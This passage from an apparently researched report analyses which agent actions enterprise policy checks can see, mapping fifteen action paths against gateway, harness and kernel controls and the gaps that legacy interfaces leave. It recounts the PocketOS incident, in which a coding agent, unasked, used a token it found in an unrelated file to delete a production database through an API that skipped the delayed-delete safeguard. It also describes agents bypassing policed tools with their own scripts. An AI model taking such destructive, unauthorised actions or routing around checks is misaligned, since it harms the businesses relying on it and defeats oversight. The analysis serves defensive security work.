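# Uncovered attack surface in enterprise AI agent deployments: legacy services, ungoverned paths and residual risk

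## Agents, policy checks and residual risk

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out. Companies use agents to process invoices, answer customers, update records and write code. This work requires access to real systems, so companies use policy checks, in which a separate program compares an action with the company's rules before it runs and then allows or blocks it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) base *guardscope*, a framework for measuring what such checks cover, on the premise that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. An action that reaches the company's systems by another route goes unchecked. The harm it could do is part of the company's residual risk, the risk that remains after the company has applied its controls.

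An agent can take an unchecked route without an attacker steering it, for example because it has misunderstood its task. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors among the risks of agents. It also lists models that nobody has tampered with, whose behaviour may still threaten a system.

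The term "agent" is still loosely defined. Anthropic (2026), the AI developer, said so in its response to NIST's request, and described agents broadly as systems that determine what actions to take and then take them.

### One invoice, from request to payment

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's accounts department uses an AI agent. A clerk tells the agent to process a £1,800 invoice from a garage that repaired a policyholder's car.

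The model can only produce text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies the clerk's request, the invoice and a list of available tools. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here a lookup of a purchase order by number. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again. After similar lookups of the supplier record, the agreed price and the claim file, the model produces a call that names the payment tool, the garage and the amount.

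That call travels over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data that Anthropic developed and later donated to the Linux Foundation. The insurer has installed a gateway between the harness and the payment tool. A gateway is one kind of enforcement point, which holds an action until policy allows it. The rules are usually kept in a separate policy decision point. The gateway sends it a description of the call and waits for the answer.

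*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a system of this kind that Shaw built. Oathpost's description of a call includes the caller's identity and role, the tool, the arguments, the destination and some counts of recent calls. The decision point returns "allow" or "deny", with a verdict on every rule. If it is down or unreachable, it returns nothing, and a default chosen beforehand either refuses the action (fail closed) or lets it proceed (fail open). Oathpost's default is to fail open and raise an alert.

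Suppose the insurer's rules require a known supplier and an amount under £5,000. The garage's invoice meets both conditions, so the gateway forwards the call to the payment tool, which logs in to the payment system and pays the garage. The tool logs in with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of who is calling.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes a harder version of the case. An invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee in the same position would recognise a new commitment and take it to a manager. Conventional payment software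 would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and go ahead. For OpenAI, the question is whether the renewal is part of the task, which cannot be determined by checking that the credential works and the payment is under the limit.

### The requirement that every access be checked

Anderson (1972) set out the theory behind these policy checks in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. It described the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

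Anderson also gave an example of how a sound check can miss things. On the HIS 635, a mainframe, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write anything outside that area, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement suspended. The hardware check worked on everything that reached it, but a large body of code acted on the user's behalf without being checked. If the supervisor is counted as part of the check, then the check ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test.

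Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out the design principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. The paper also describes protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door, and this description fits agents well.

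A gateway checks the requests that pass through it. The deployment around it has to stop the agent from reaching the payment system any other way, using controls such as network rules and limits on who holds which credential.

With fixed software, a company can often tolerate gaps in its policy checks. Developers wrote the program's calls in advance, so a reviewer can read the code, list the calls and put a check on each one. A missing check does little harm if the program never makes the call it would cover. A company can't rely on this with agents. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress that the model chooses the actions, their order and their number as it works, and may choose differently the next time. Their clearest example is an agent that writes its own helper function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that the company had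 put under policy.

That paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and its view in March 2026 was that most deployed enterprise agents could not run code so freely. The number that can may be growing. OpenAI's August guide lists shell commands among the things a harness on a company's own machine may execute.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that mistakes that leave an unwanted access path open go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use does not usually include attempts to exercise such paths. This is doubtful for agents. Anthropic describes the ability to find paths the user did not spell out as what makes an agent useful, and an agent blocked on the approved route may look for another. Kaptein and colleagues warn that new restrictions can themselves push agents towards routes nobody anticipated. A gap that caused no harm for ten years may therefore be used in routine work once an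 agent is deployed, though neither Anthropic nor Kaptein and colleagues measure how often this happens.

One response is to make sure the monitor covers every path first. *Kairos* (2026) proposes isolating the agent and putting the monitor at the boundary of the isolated environment, where every event in either direction has to pass. Coverage then no longer depends on which interface the agent uses, whereas a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls receives only the actions the agent declares. This makes complete mediation achievable for an agent, but the monitor may have less information about each event. It can only approximate where a piece of data came from, and nobody can specify the user's intent for it in advance, so if it can only allow or refuse, it will either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

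### Attack surface when nobody is attacking

NIST's glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. This definition fits an outside attacker better than an agent that is already inside the system with a valid login. For agents, it makes more sense to define a deployment's uncovered attack surface as the set of actions that could take effect unchecked, whoever or whatever triggers them.

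Anderson complained in 1972 that commercial designers had planned only for accidents and dismissed the idea of a malicious user. Anthropic now has the opposite complaint about NIST's guidance. It says the guidance covers outside attackers and deliberate misuse but has no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

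Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) reports on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each task repeated five times. The same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under the same conditions. Models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable. Newer models may do better, and the study did not look at whether agents went around policy checks. Still, the inconsistency it found suggests that a hundred runs that all went through the gateway are poor evidence that the next one will.

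An attacker can also steer an agent towards an action the attacker chooses by hiding instructions in a document the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Attacks and honest mistakes happen through the same gaps, so closing a gap deals with both.

### Not every bad action is an uncovered one

Go back to the document-signing subscription and let the insurer's agent renew it in different ways.

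Suppose the insurer still runs an old payment interface that predates the gateway and accepts the agent's service account, a login that software uses and that several programs often share. The agent writes a short script and pays for the renewal there. No rule runs, and the gateway has no record of the payment. The payment is an uncovered action, meaning one that can take effect without crossing any enforcement point. An action counts as uncovered even if no agent has ever taken it. If a network filter blocks the route to the old interface, the action is no longer uncovered, even though no policy check has run on it. Toyoda and colleagues call that outcome "prevented" and distinguish it from "checked" and "bypassed".

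Suppose the payment goes through the gateway, which checks the supplier and the amount, finds both acceptable and allows the renewal. The check covers the action but gives the wrong result because nobody wrote a rule about new contracts. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions, states that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. A policy that checks one call at a time cannot include rules about sequences of calls. Reading a customer database and sending an outside email may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other may leak data. The software around a good policy can also fail. Shaw describes front ends that drop an argument when passing a call to the decision point, or that forward a call the decision point has denied.

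Finally, suppose a manager approved the renewal, the policy took account of the approval, and a month later the insurer switched to a different product. The money was wasted, although every part of the decision was right when it was made. Bad data can also cause a loss when the check works correctly, with worse consequences. In an example from *Agenra*, the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up an address, but a compromised directory returns the wrong one. The equivalent in an accounts department is a correctly processed payment to a supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed.

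People tend to classify all of these as "the agent did something it shouldn't have" and then choose the wrong remedy. Better rules won't stop a payment that is never checked against them, and closing the old interface won't fix a policy that omits contracts. The gateway's log will contain the misjudged renewal and the unlucky one but not the uncovered one, so a company that studies only that log will conclude that the problem is the wording of its policy.

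The same harm can result from an incomplete policy or an uncovered action, so someone has to trace the path, meaning the channel the action took from the model's choice to its effect. In the calendar invitation example, the policy was incomplete if calendar edits pass through the gateway, and the action was uncovered if they do not.

Shaw found that one of Oathpost's four enforcement points, a hook that runs before each of a coding agent's tool calls, failed to consult the decision point whenever a call contained a whole number of 2<sup>53</sup> or more. In fail-open sessions, the hook did not stop the call, and only a counter of missing records went up. The fault appeared in 5 of 1,360 generated test cases. Such a call counts as covered because it crossed an enforcement point, even though it was never checked against policy, so coverage does not guarantee that an action is safe.

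Residual risk includes all of these cases. NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry gives slightly different definitions of the term, including the portion of risk left after an organisation has applied its security measures, and the risk left after it has documented and performed its responses. The second definition suits a company that keeps a register of known risks and signs off what remains. However, a company cannot document a response to a route it has not found, so the first definition is safer for uncovered actions. The first is also close to what OpenAI calls an agent's effective blast radius, the harm still possible once the company's controls are in force.

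## Which actions a policy check can and cannot see

The insurer's gateway can check only the requests that pass between the harness and the payment tool. A check inside the harness would also receive a request to run a script. A check in the operating system would detect the script's attempt to connect to the old payment interface, but not the reason for it, and probably not the amount.

Toyoda and colleagues worked through these differences by listing 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and eight designs for placing a check, then reasoning out what happens in each of the 120 combinations. They took the paths from the routes that actions follow in real harnesses. Two AI models also proposed lists, and the people and models reviewed one another's versions until they settled on one. This method is reasonable, but it doesn't prove the list complete, so a company that finds another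 path should add it.

### The fifteen paths

Some tools are functions inside the harness program. If the insurer's agent uses one to add up the lines of an invoice, the work happens in memory and nothing outside the harness changes. But a function that saves the invoice to a shared folder has to call the operating system to write the file. A harness can also act on the model's reply without a tool call, for example by saving a corrected letter included in the reply.

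The harness can start other programs. An agent merging forty claim forms might run a PDF converter and wait for it to finish. It might also start a program that keeps running after the tool call returns, such as one that copies new files to a backup folder. Toyoda and colleagues count this background work as a separate path because any check on the original call happened before that work.

A script can open its own network connection, for example to download exchange rates or reach the old payment interface. It can also send a request to another program on the same machine, such as a database or mail program, which then acts on the request or passes it on.

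Agents can reach tool servers, the programs that offer them tools (usually over MCP), by four paths. The insurer's harness reaches the payment server over HTTP. A calendar tool might instead run on the clerk's laptop, as a child process that exchanges messages with the harness over standard input and output. Some local tool servers use other channels on the machine, such as a named pipe. One tool can also call another. If the agent calls a "month-end" function inside the harness, and that function calls the payment server, a check on the first call receives the function's name and may never receive the payment request.

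An agent can delegate work, for instance by asking a second agent to review a repair estimate. The second agent may share the first one's harness or run elsewhere. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. They add that a delegated agent can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan, so a check on the original request may be out of date by the time the work takes effect.

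Scheduled jobs raise a similar problem. If the agent adds a nightly report to the machine's scheduler, the scheduler starts the report, not the harness. The only link back to the agent is the record that it submitted the job.

The remaining two paths are MCP messages that are not tool calls. The agent can fetch a customer's file as a "resource", which MCP treats differently from a call to a lookup tool even if both return the same contents. A tool server can also send a request to the harness. For example, an expenses server might request a missing cost code from the clerk, or request that the harness run the model on some text.

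### Eight designs and what they check

The first design has no check, which leaves every path uncovered. A plain gateway checks calls from the harness to tool servers over HTTP. Toyoda and colleagues also describe a gateway on a network that blocks all other outgoing connections, and a stricter version that also routes calls to local tool servers through the gateway. Other designs use the harness's own permission settings, those settings plus a plain gateway, or a policy engine inside the agent's process. The last design puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs or use the network.

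In the table below, "prevents" means that a network block outside the policy stops the action, and "depends" means that the company's system setup determines the outcome. The three designs that work inside the harness share a column because their results in the paper are identical.

| Path | Plain gateway | Gateway, other traffic blocked | Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | Harness permissions, with or without a gateway, or in-process engine | Kernel |
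|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool function working in memory | misses | misses | misses | checks | misses |
| Tool function using files or network directly | misses | misses | misses | misses | checks |
| Reply acted on without a tool call | misses | depends | depends | misses | checks |
| Child program | misses | misses | misses | checks | checks |
| Background program | misses | misses | misses | misses | checks |
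| Direct network connection | misses | prevents | prevents | misses | checks |
| Helper on the same machine | misses | misses | misses | misses | checks |
| Tool server over HTTP | checks | checks | checks | checks | checks |
| Tool server over standard input and output | misses | misses | checks | checks | checks |
| Tool server over another local channel | misses | misses | checks | checks | checks |
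| Tool server called by another tool | depends | depends | depends | misses | checks |
| Delegation to another agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checks |
| Scheduled job | misses | misses | misses | misses | depends |
| Agent's MCP message that is not a tool call | depends | depends | depends | misses | checks |
| Tool server's request to the harness | misses | misses | misses | misses | checks |
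| **Paths checked** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **13** |

A plain gateway checks one path, the harness's permissions check five, and a kernel control could check 13. Without a kernel control, every design leaves five paths unchecked: tool functions that use files or the network directly, background programs, helpers on the same machine, scheduled jobs and requests from tool servers.

The "depends" entries are mostly determined by how the components are connected. A gateway checks a payment made by the month-end function if that function sends its own call through the gateway. The gateway also checks a request for a customer file if it decodes MCP messages and applies rules to that type of message. The harness checks a second agent's actions if that agent inherits the same settings or uses the same dispatcher, the part of the harness that runs tool calls. A kernel control checks a scheduled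 job only if the job does something the control monitors.

Only 32 of the table's 120 cells were measured. The other 88, including every "depends", were derived by reasoning and have not been tested. The test workload used four of the 15 paths: direct file and network use by a tool function, direct network connections, tool calls over HTTP, and tool calls over standard input and output. The measurements fit the table except in the kernel column, where the tested control missed all seven tool calls. A kernel control checks only the event types its developers attached it to, so 13 paths is the most a control in that position can check, and a real product may check fewer.

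### The table against real products

Toyoda and colleagues use the file tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as their example of a tool function that accesses files directly. According to the table, harness permissions miss that path, but Anthropic documents that Claude Code's tools for reading, editing and writing files follow its permission rules.

The two accounts are compatible if "checked" refers to the tool call and "missed" refers to the code behind it. A permission rule can compare the file named in a tool call with a list of forbidden folders, but it can't detect whether the tool's code also sends a copy of the file somewhere else. This limit hardly matters for a built-in tool that does exactly what its call specifies, but it matters a good deal for a tool from an outside supplier. So one of the five paths that escape the check does so only partly, and how much depends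 on the tool.

Claude Code also has a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file tools and local MCP servers run outside it. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont's guidance for its own users, describes the most common mistake as assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. To keep the agent out of its medical records, the insurer has to block the records folder in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules, because the agent can reach the files through either shell commands or its file tools.

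The harness's "checks" entry for child programs is weaker than it looks, because a check that approves "run the month-end script" may not have access to the script's contents. Toyoda and colleagues reason that the check on a tool call covers whatever a child program does, since the program finishes within the call that started it. But Anthropic warns that a rule about shell commands matches the text of the command and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

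Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed ActPlane, the kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, and compared it with three systems that check tool calls. They took 38 rules from real software projects, such as a ban on deleting certain data, and had an AI agent break each rule in three ways: in an ordinary tool call, through a script, and with the forbidden step inside a file that had a harmless-looking purpose. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations, while the other three systems detected between 34% and 40%.

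All the systems did about equally well on the ordinary tool calls. They differed on the other two versions, and the tool-call checks caught almost nothing on the third. The developers ran these tests on their own system, using coding tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to an accounts department. The checks failed because they approved the start of a program and received no information about what happened next, which would also be a problem in an accounts department.

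The row on requests from tool servers is going out of date. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, released a version in July that changes how these requests work. Under the new version, a server that needs a cost code requests it in its reply, and the harness repeats the original call with the answer attached. A gateway that handles the original call should then receive the whole exchange, which would change this row from "misses" to "depends" for HTTP servers, though Toyoda and colleagues did not test this. The older method for a server to request a model run from the harness will keep working for at least twelve months, so many companies will have both.

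The same release requires each HTTP request to include the message type and tool name in its headers, which precede the body. A gateway can now distinguish a tool call from a resource request without reading the body, which makes it easier to cover MCP messages that are not tool calls. However, a gateway that reads only the headers could detect a call to the payment tool but not the payment amount.

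### Coverage against meaning

A policy check in the kernel covers far more paths than a check anywhere else. It completely misses only work in memory, which by definition has no effect outside the harness. But a check also needs enough information to apply the company's rules, and very little of that information is available in the kernel.

For the garage's £1,800 invoice, the gateway receives the name of the payment tool, the supplier and the amount. The harness has these and the session, so a rule there could also take account of what the agent did earlier in the same task. A kernel control receives a record that one process, started by another, opened a connection to a particular address. It could enforce "this agent must never connect to the old payment interface" but not "pay no more than £5,000", because the record doesn't include the amount.

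It also receives events from every other program on the machine, and nothing in an event identifies the tool or session that caused it. Toyoda and colleagues say that linking a kernel event to a particular agent action requires matching it against another check's records.

Zheng and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how many rules a kernel control could enforce for coding agents. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for their agents and found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or set conditions on something. About 17% concerned only how the agent should reason or communicate, and checking another 38% required looking inside files. A kernel control could decide the remaining 45% from system events, including 16% that need a memory of earlier events, such as "run the tests before saving this version".

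Many of those rules are also too vague to enforce as written. Among the rules that concerned files, programs or other observable actions, only 26% contained all the names and commands that a check would need. The others relied on knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, someone has to work out what "the full test suite" refers to before a kernel check can look for it. ActPlane lets an agent translate the rules into kernel checks, but prevents it from weakening any rule that existed before it started. Kernel checks would probably suit fewer of an insurer's rules, because rules about suppliers, amounts and claims depend on the contents of a request.

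The lack of meaning also causes a problem after the kernel blocks an action, because the agent may not learn which rule it broke or how to comply. When ActPlane explained both, the agent went on to comply in 98% of detected violations, compared with 31% when ActPlane returned only a generic refusal.

One possible remedy is to record an agent's intentions and their effects together. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, verified programs inside the kernel. It reads the agent's encrypted traffic to identify what the agent intends, and tracks system activity to see the effect. AgentSight is only a monitoring tool, so it helps a company understand an action but does not hold the action until policy allows it.

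In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue that checks belong in the network because an agent can't be trusted to police its own disclosures. An attacker who misleads the agent misleads the guard as well. A check outside the agent avoids this, provided that all traffic passes through it. But they concede that fixed network rules are coarse. Such rules can stop the agent from contacting an unapproved company but can't stop it from telling an approved one too much.

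They would therefore add a second component that judges each request in context, but they have not tested this proposal. They acknowledge two weaknesses: an attacker could distort the context that the agent supplies, and the company still learns nothing about what an outside service does with data it has received. A third weakness concerns file access, which they also expect the check to intercept. A program that writes to a local disk sends nothing over the network, so the company would have to redirect that access through the check or control it another way.

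Even checks that work with whole requests receive different parts of them. Among the enforcement points in Shaw's Oathpost, a wrapper inside the agent's process has every argument of the call but no network destination. A network proxy has the destination and the main fields of the message but not the tool's definition. It also has no record of who delegated the work, because an ordinary web request has no place for one. The gateway takes the caller's identity from its own configuration, so it can't apply a rule that depends on how each caller logged in.

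These differences can disable a rule without anyone noticing. Suppose the insurer writes a rule that payments may go only to its bank's address, and enforces it at a gateway that nobody has configured to work out destinations. In Oathpost, the decision point receives a call with no destination, marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the payment. The record shows this. Of 859 test cases about destinations, the proxy could present 831 to the decision point and the gateway three. Shaw attributes most of the gateway's shortfall to the way the tests drove it, so the numbers mainly reflect what the tests reached, rather than what a well-configured gateway could do.

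A gateway may also lack information about results. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit supplied the main gateway in Toyoda and colleagues' tests. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit's log records what the agent attempted and whether policy allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. If the insurer's log shows an approved payment, someone still has to ask the bank whether the garage received it. Microsoft also warns that the toolkit allows every action when no policy is loaded, even though a dashboard may describe the agent as "governed".

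### What combining designs adds

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining designs gives a company more information about each action but no more coverage. Their conclusion concerns combinations below the kernel, and it is correct for the five escaping paths. If neither a gateway nor a harness setting checks a scheduled job, using both will not check it either. The conclusion also holds for a company that already uses harness permissions and is considering adding a gateway, as long as it counts only the paths that a design checks in every case. This is because even the strictest gateway checks only three paths, and the harness already checks all three.

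But the paper's table contradicts the broader claim. A network block prevents direct connections, which harness permissions miss. A gateway combined with this block handles two paths, checking one and preventing the other, or four if the local tool servers also go through the gateway. Harness permissions handle five. Together they handle six, and four more depend on how the deployment is set up, so a careful company might reach ten. Combining the controls therefore leaves fewer actions that can take effect unchecked.

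The table may understate what a network block can stop. Toyoda and colleagues mark a reply acted on without a tool call as "depends" under a network block, because the block stops the action if its effect is a network connection. By the same reasoning, the block would also stop outside connections from a background program or a tool function, provided that it runs inside the blocked environment. The block would not stop changes to files on the local disk, and it would stop a connection to the old payment interface only if it also covered addresses inside the company.

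The paper's results for harness permissions plus a plain gateway also appear to contain an error. For the gateway alone, the paper marks both a tool server called by another tool and an MCP message that is not a tool call as "depends". When harness permissions are added, both change to "misses", but adding permissions should not stop a gateway from checking messages that still pass through it. The error makes the combination look less useful than it is, and the tests could not have exposed it because the workload exercised neither path.

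Harness permissions and a kernel control make the strongest pair. The harness checks in-memory work that the kernel misses, and it has the tool names and arguments that the kernel lacks. In principle, only the coverage of scheduled jobs would still depend on the set-up. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining these two layers. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.9% on recorded agent work and at most 8.4% on a much heavier task.

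However, few companies can buy such a pair. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products, mostly from documentation. Gateways formed the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system they found that enforces agent policy from the kernel. A kernel control also has to run on the same machine as the agent, so the insurer could install one on its own servers, but not for an agent that a software supplier runs on the insurer's behalf.

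## Why legacy services so often fall outside the checks

The insurer's old payment interface is still running because other programs depend on it. A nightly job pays recurring bills through it, and a reporting tool collects payment statuses from it. When the insurer bought a gateway for its agent, nobody moved those programs to the gateway, so the old interface stayed open.

The interface is a legacy service, meaning an older system or interface still in use that predates the current policy controls or cannot support them. Even a forty-year-old mainframe can be as well covered as a new web service if every call from the agent goes through the gateway and the gateway can interpret those calls. In practice, several problems make this difficult, and one old system may have most of them.

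### What keeps old systems outside the checks

Companies often add a safeguard to the interface that people use and leave older interfaces unchanged. Railway, which hosts software and databases for other companies, did this with deletions. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains what happens when a customer uses the web dashboard to delete a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. The server first checks that the user is an administrator with access to that environment, and asks for a second login step if the user has set one up. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, who can cancel it.

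Railway's code delays deleting a volume only if the request asks for a delay and identifies both the user and the set of changes it belongs to. If any of these is missing, the code deletes the volume immediately. An interface written before the delay existed would probably not supply them, so its callers would get immediate deletion even though nobody decided they should.

A service account shared by several programs needs every permission that any of them needs, and an agent that obtains the login gets them all. The insurer's nightly job, reporting tool and payment tool all log in to the old interface with one such account. The insurer can't block the account to keep an agent out, because the recurring bills would go unpaid. After a wrong payment, the log identifies only the account, so someone has to compare timestamps to work out which program was responsible.

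Where the credentials are stored often determines whether the agent can use an old interface. If only the payment tool has them, a script written by the agent can connect to the interface but can't log in. If somebody left a copy in a configuration file that the agent can read, the script can pay anyone the account can pay. When a credential never expires, people have years to leave such copies, and each copy is more dangerous if the credential grants broad access.

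New products can have this weakness too. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warns users of Prisma Postgres, a hosted database service, that anyone with a connection string can read and write the whole database. Customers can't restrict the string to certain tables or make it read-only, and creating a new one doesn't disable the old one.

Some old systems accept requests in a format that a gateway can't read by default. Suppose the insurer's claims system takes payments as an overnight batch file, with one payment per line and the amount in characters 31 to 40. An agent that submits 400 payments makes only one tool call, "upload file". The gateway can apply the £5,000 limit only if someone writes code to read that layout. The claims system also makes the payments hours after the check, so another program could change the file in between.

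Actions on terminals and desktop programs are even harder to check. On a mainframe terminal, the same function key might approve a claim on one screen and delete it on the next. An agent that operates a desktop program sends mouse clicks, so the check receives a pair of coordinates. To evaluate either action, the check would also need a reliable record of what was on the screen at the time.

Adding a check usually requires changing the old software, for example by making it send requests to a new address or include the name of the person responsible. An insurer, for instance, may be unable to make that change because the supplier has closed or nobody has the source code. Sometimes the owner could easily change the software but has customers who depend on it staying the same.

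Putting a modern tool in front of a legacy system can still leave some of the system's actions unchecked. Suppose the insurer buys an MCP server for its policy records, with a tool called "change address". The gateway receives the policy number and the new address, and approves the call. Behind the tool, a routine from 1998 updates the address, recalculates the premium for the new postcode, and cancels the policy if the new address is in a flood zone. The gateway applies no rule to the cancellation, but the insurer's figures count the call as checked. The developer who wrote the tool may not have known that the routine could cancel a policy.

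### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS lost its production database because one interface lacked a safeguard and a credential granted too much access. The company sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

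The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It looked for a credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent used the token to send one request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the production volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

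Some reports give the wrong date. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists 24 April, which fits Crane's account. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the mistake described here is plausible because the request identified the volume by a code that did not indicate its environment.

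Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said in a statement that the agent had called "a legacy endpoint" that lacked the delayed-delete logic (reported in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). An endpoint is an address at which a service accepts requests. This one was old but still in active use. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the API as one that customers' deployment scripts had always relied on.

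Railway had already documented the difference between its dashboard and its API, but had not yet removed it. Another customer had deleted the wrong production volume through the same API on 13 April, and asked on Railway's support forum whether anyone could recover the data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied, apparently within days, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The API's documentation also stated that deletion was permanent.

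Crane believed the volume's backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data.

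Railway could restore the data because it kept separate disaster backups at another site. Cooper said that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery. Little or no data was therefore permanently lost, and most of the harm came from the days when nobody knew the data could be recovered.

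Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard. According to its changelog of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delayed the deletion of backups and would review how customers choose a token.

### Who was to blame

Crane blamed both suppliers. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and the agent had broken PocketOS's written rules. Railway had accepted a deletion without confirmation, stored each volume's backups in that same volume, and issued tokens that Crane called "effectively root", meaning they could do anything. Cooper first pointed to the customer's side, saying that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called the old endpoint. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that suitable tokens existed but Railway's setup process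 made it easiest to create one with too much access.

Crane's claim that customers couldn't limit the tokens by operation, environment or resource was too sweeping. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and says that a customer can narrow a project token to a single environment. A separate login scheme for outside apps lets users grant permissions one by one. The three kinds of token differ in where they work, though, and Abdelwahab describes none that could change domains but not delete volumes, which is what PocketOS needed.

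Neither account covers PocketOS's own part in much detail. PocketOS had left a working token where the agent could read it, and its only recent backups were with the company that held the original data. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if Railway had made clear what the token could do. That is a fair complaint about Railway, but a company that lets an agent read its files still has to find out what the credentials in them allow.

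### The change that would have prevented the harm

The 48-hour delay would have been enough on its own if Railway had applied it to the API. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which would have left plenty of time to cancel it. PocketOS might still have been offline briefly, but it would not have spent the weekend without its data.

The delay would have worked whichever token the agent had found and whatever it was trying to do, because it would have been part of the deletion itself. It also suits the old scripts that depend on the API. A script that deletes volumes at night can run unchanged with a delay, but a confirmation prompt would stall it until someone responded.

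A company copying this design should check what can end the delay early. In Abdelwahab's earlier description, the program that waits out the 48 hours also accepts a signal to override the wait, so an agent whose token can send that signal can still delete the data at once. The delay also doesn't help with actions that do their damage immediately, such as sending customer records to the wrong company.

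Other changes look less certain. Railway would presumably have refused the deletion if the token had been limited to staging. But Crane's token was for managing the domains of PocketOS's services, probably including the live ones, and a token limited to production could still have deleted the production volume. Keeping the token off the machine would have stopped this deletion but left Railway's other customers just as exposed. Independent backups would have saved the data without preventing the outage.

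A tool gateway alone would not have stopped the agent, because the agent ran a command that connected directly to Railway's API. Railway's own MCP server has the same limit. Abdelwahab recommends it because it offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens, and writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That can be true only of what the agent does through the server, because an agent with an account-wide token from a file on the disk can bypass it.

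Blocking all other outgoing connections might have helped, but PocketOS would probably have had to leave Railway's address open because a developer's deployment tools also need to reach it. A gateway that received the request would still have needed the right rule. A rule against agents deleting any volume would have worked, while one covering only production volumes would have required the gateway to look up the volume's environment.

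PocketOS's instructions told the agent never to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but the model received that rule only as text, and no program enforced it. Crane concluded that the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions have to enforce such rules. The incident supports this, and enforcement in the API and the deletion code would also have protected antjanlaban.

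### An older chatbot that could start newer agents

In the PocketOS case, an agent did damage through an older interface. A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for IT requests and other internal work, would have let outsiders start agents through an older interface.

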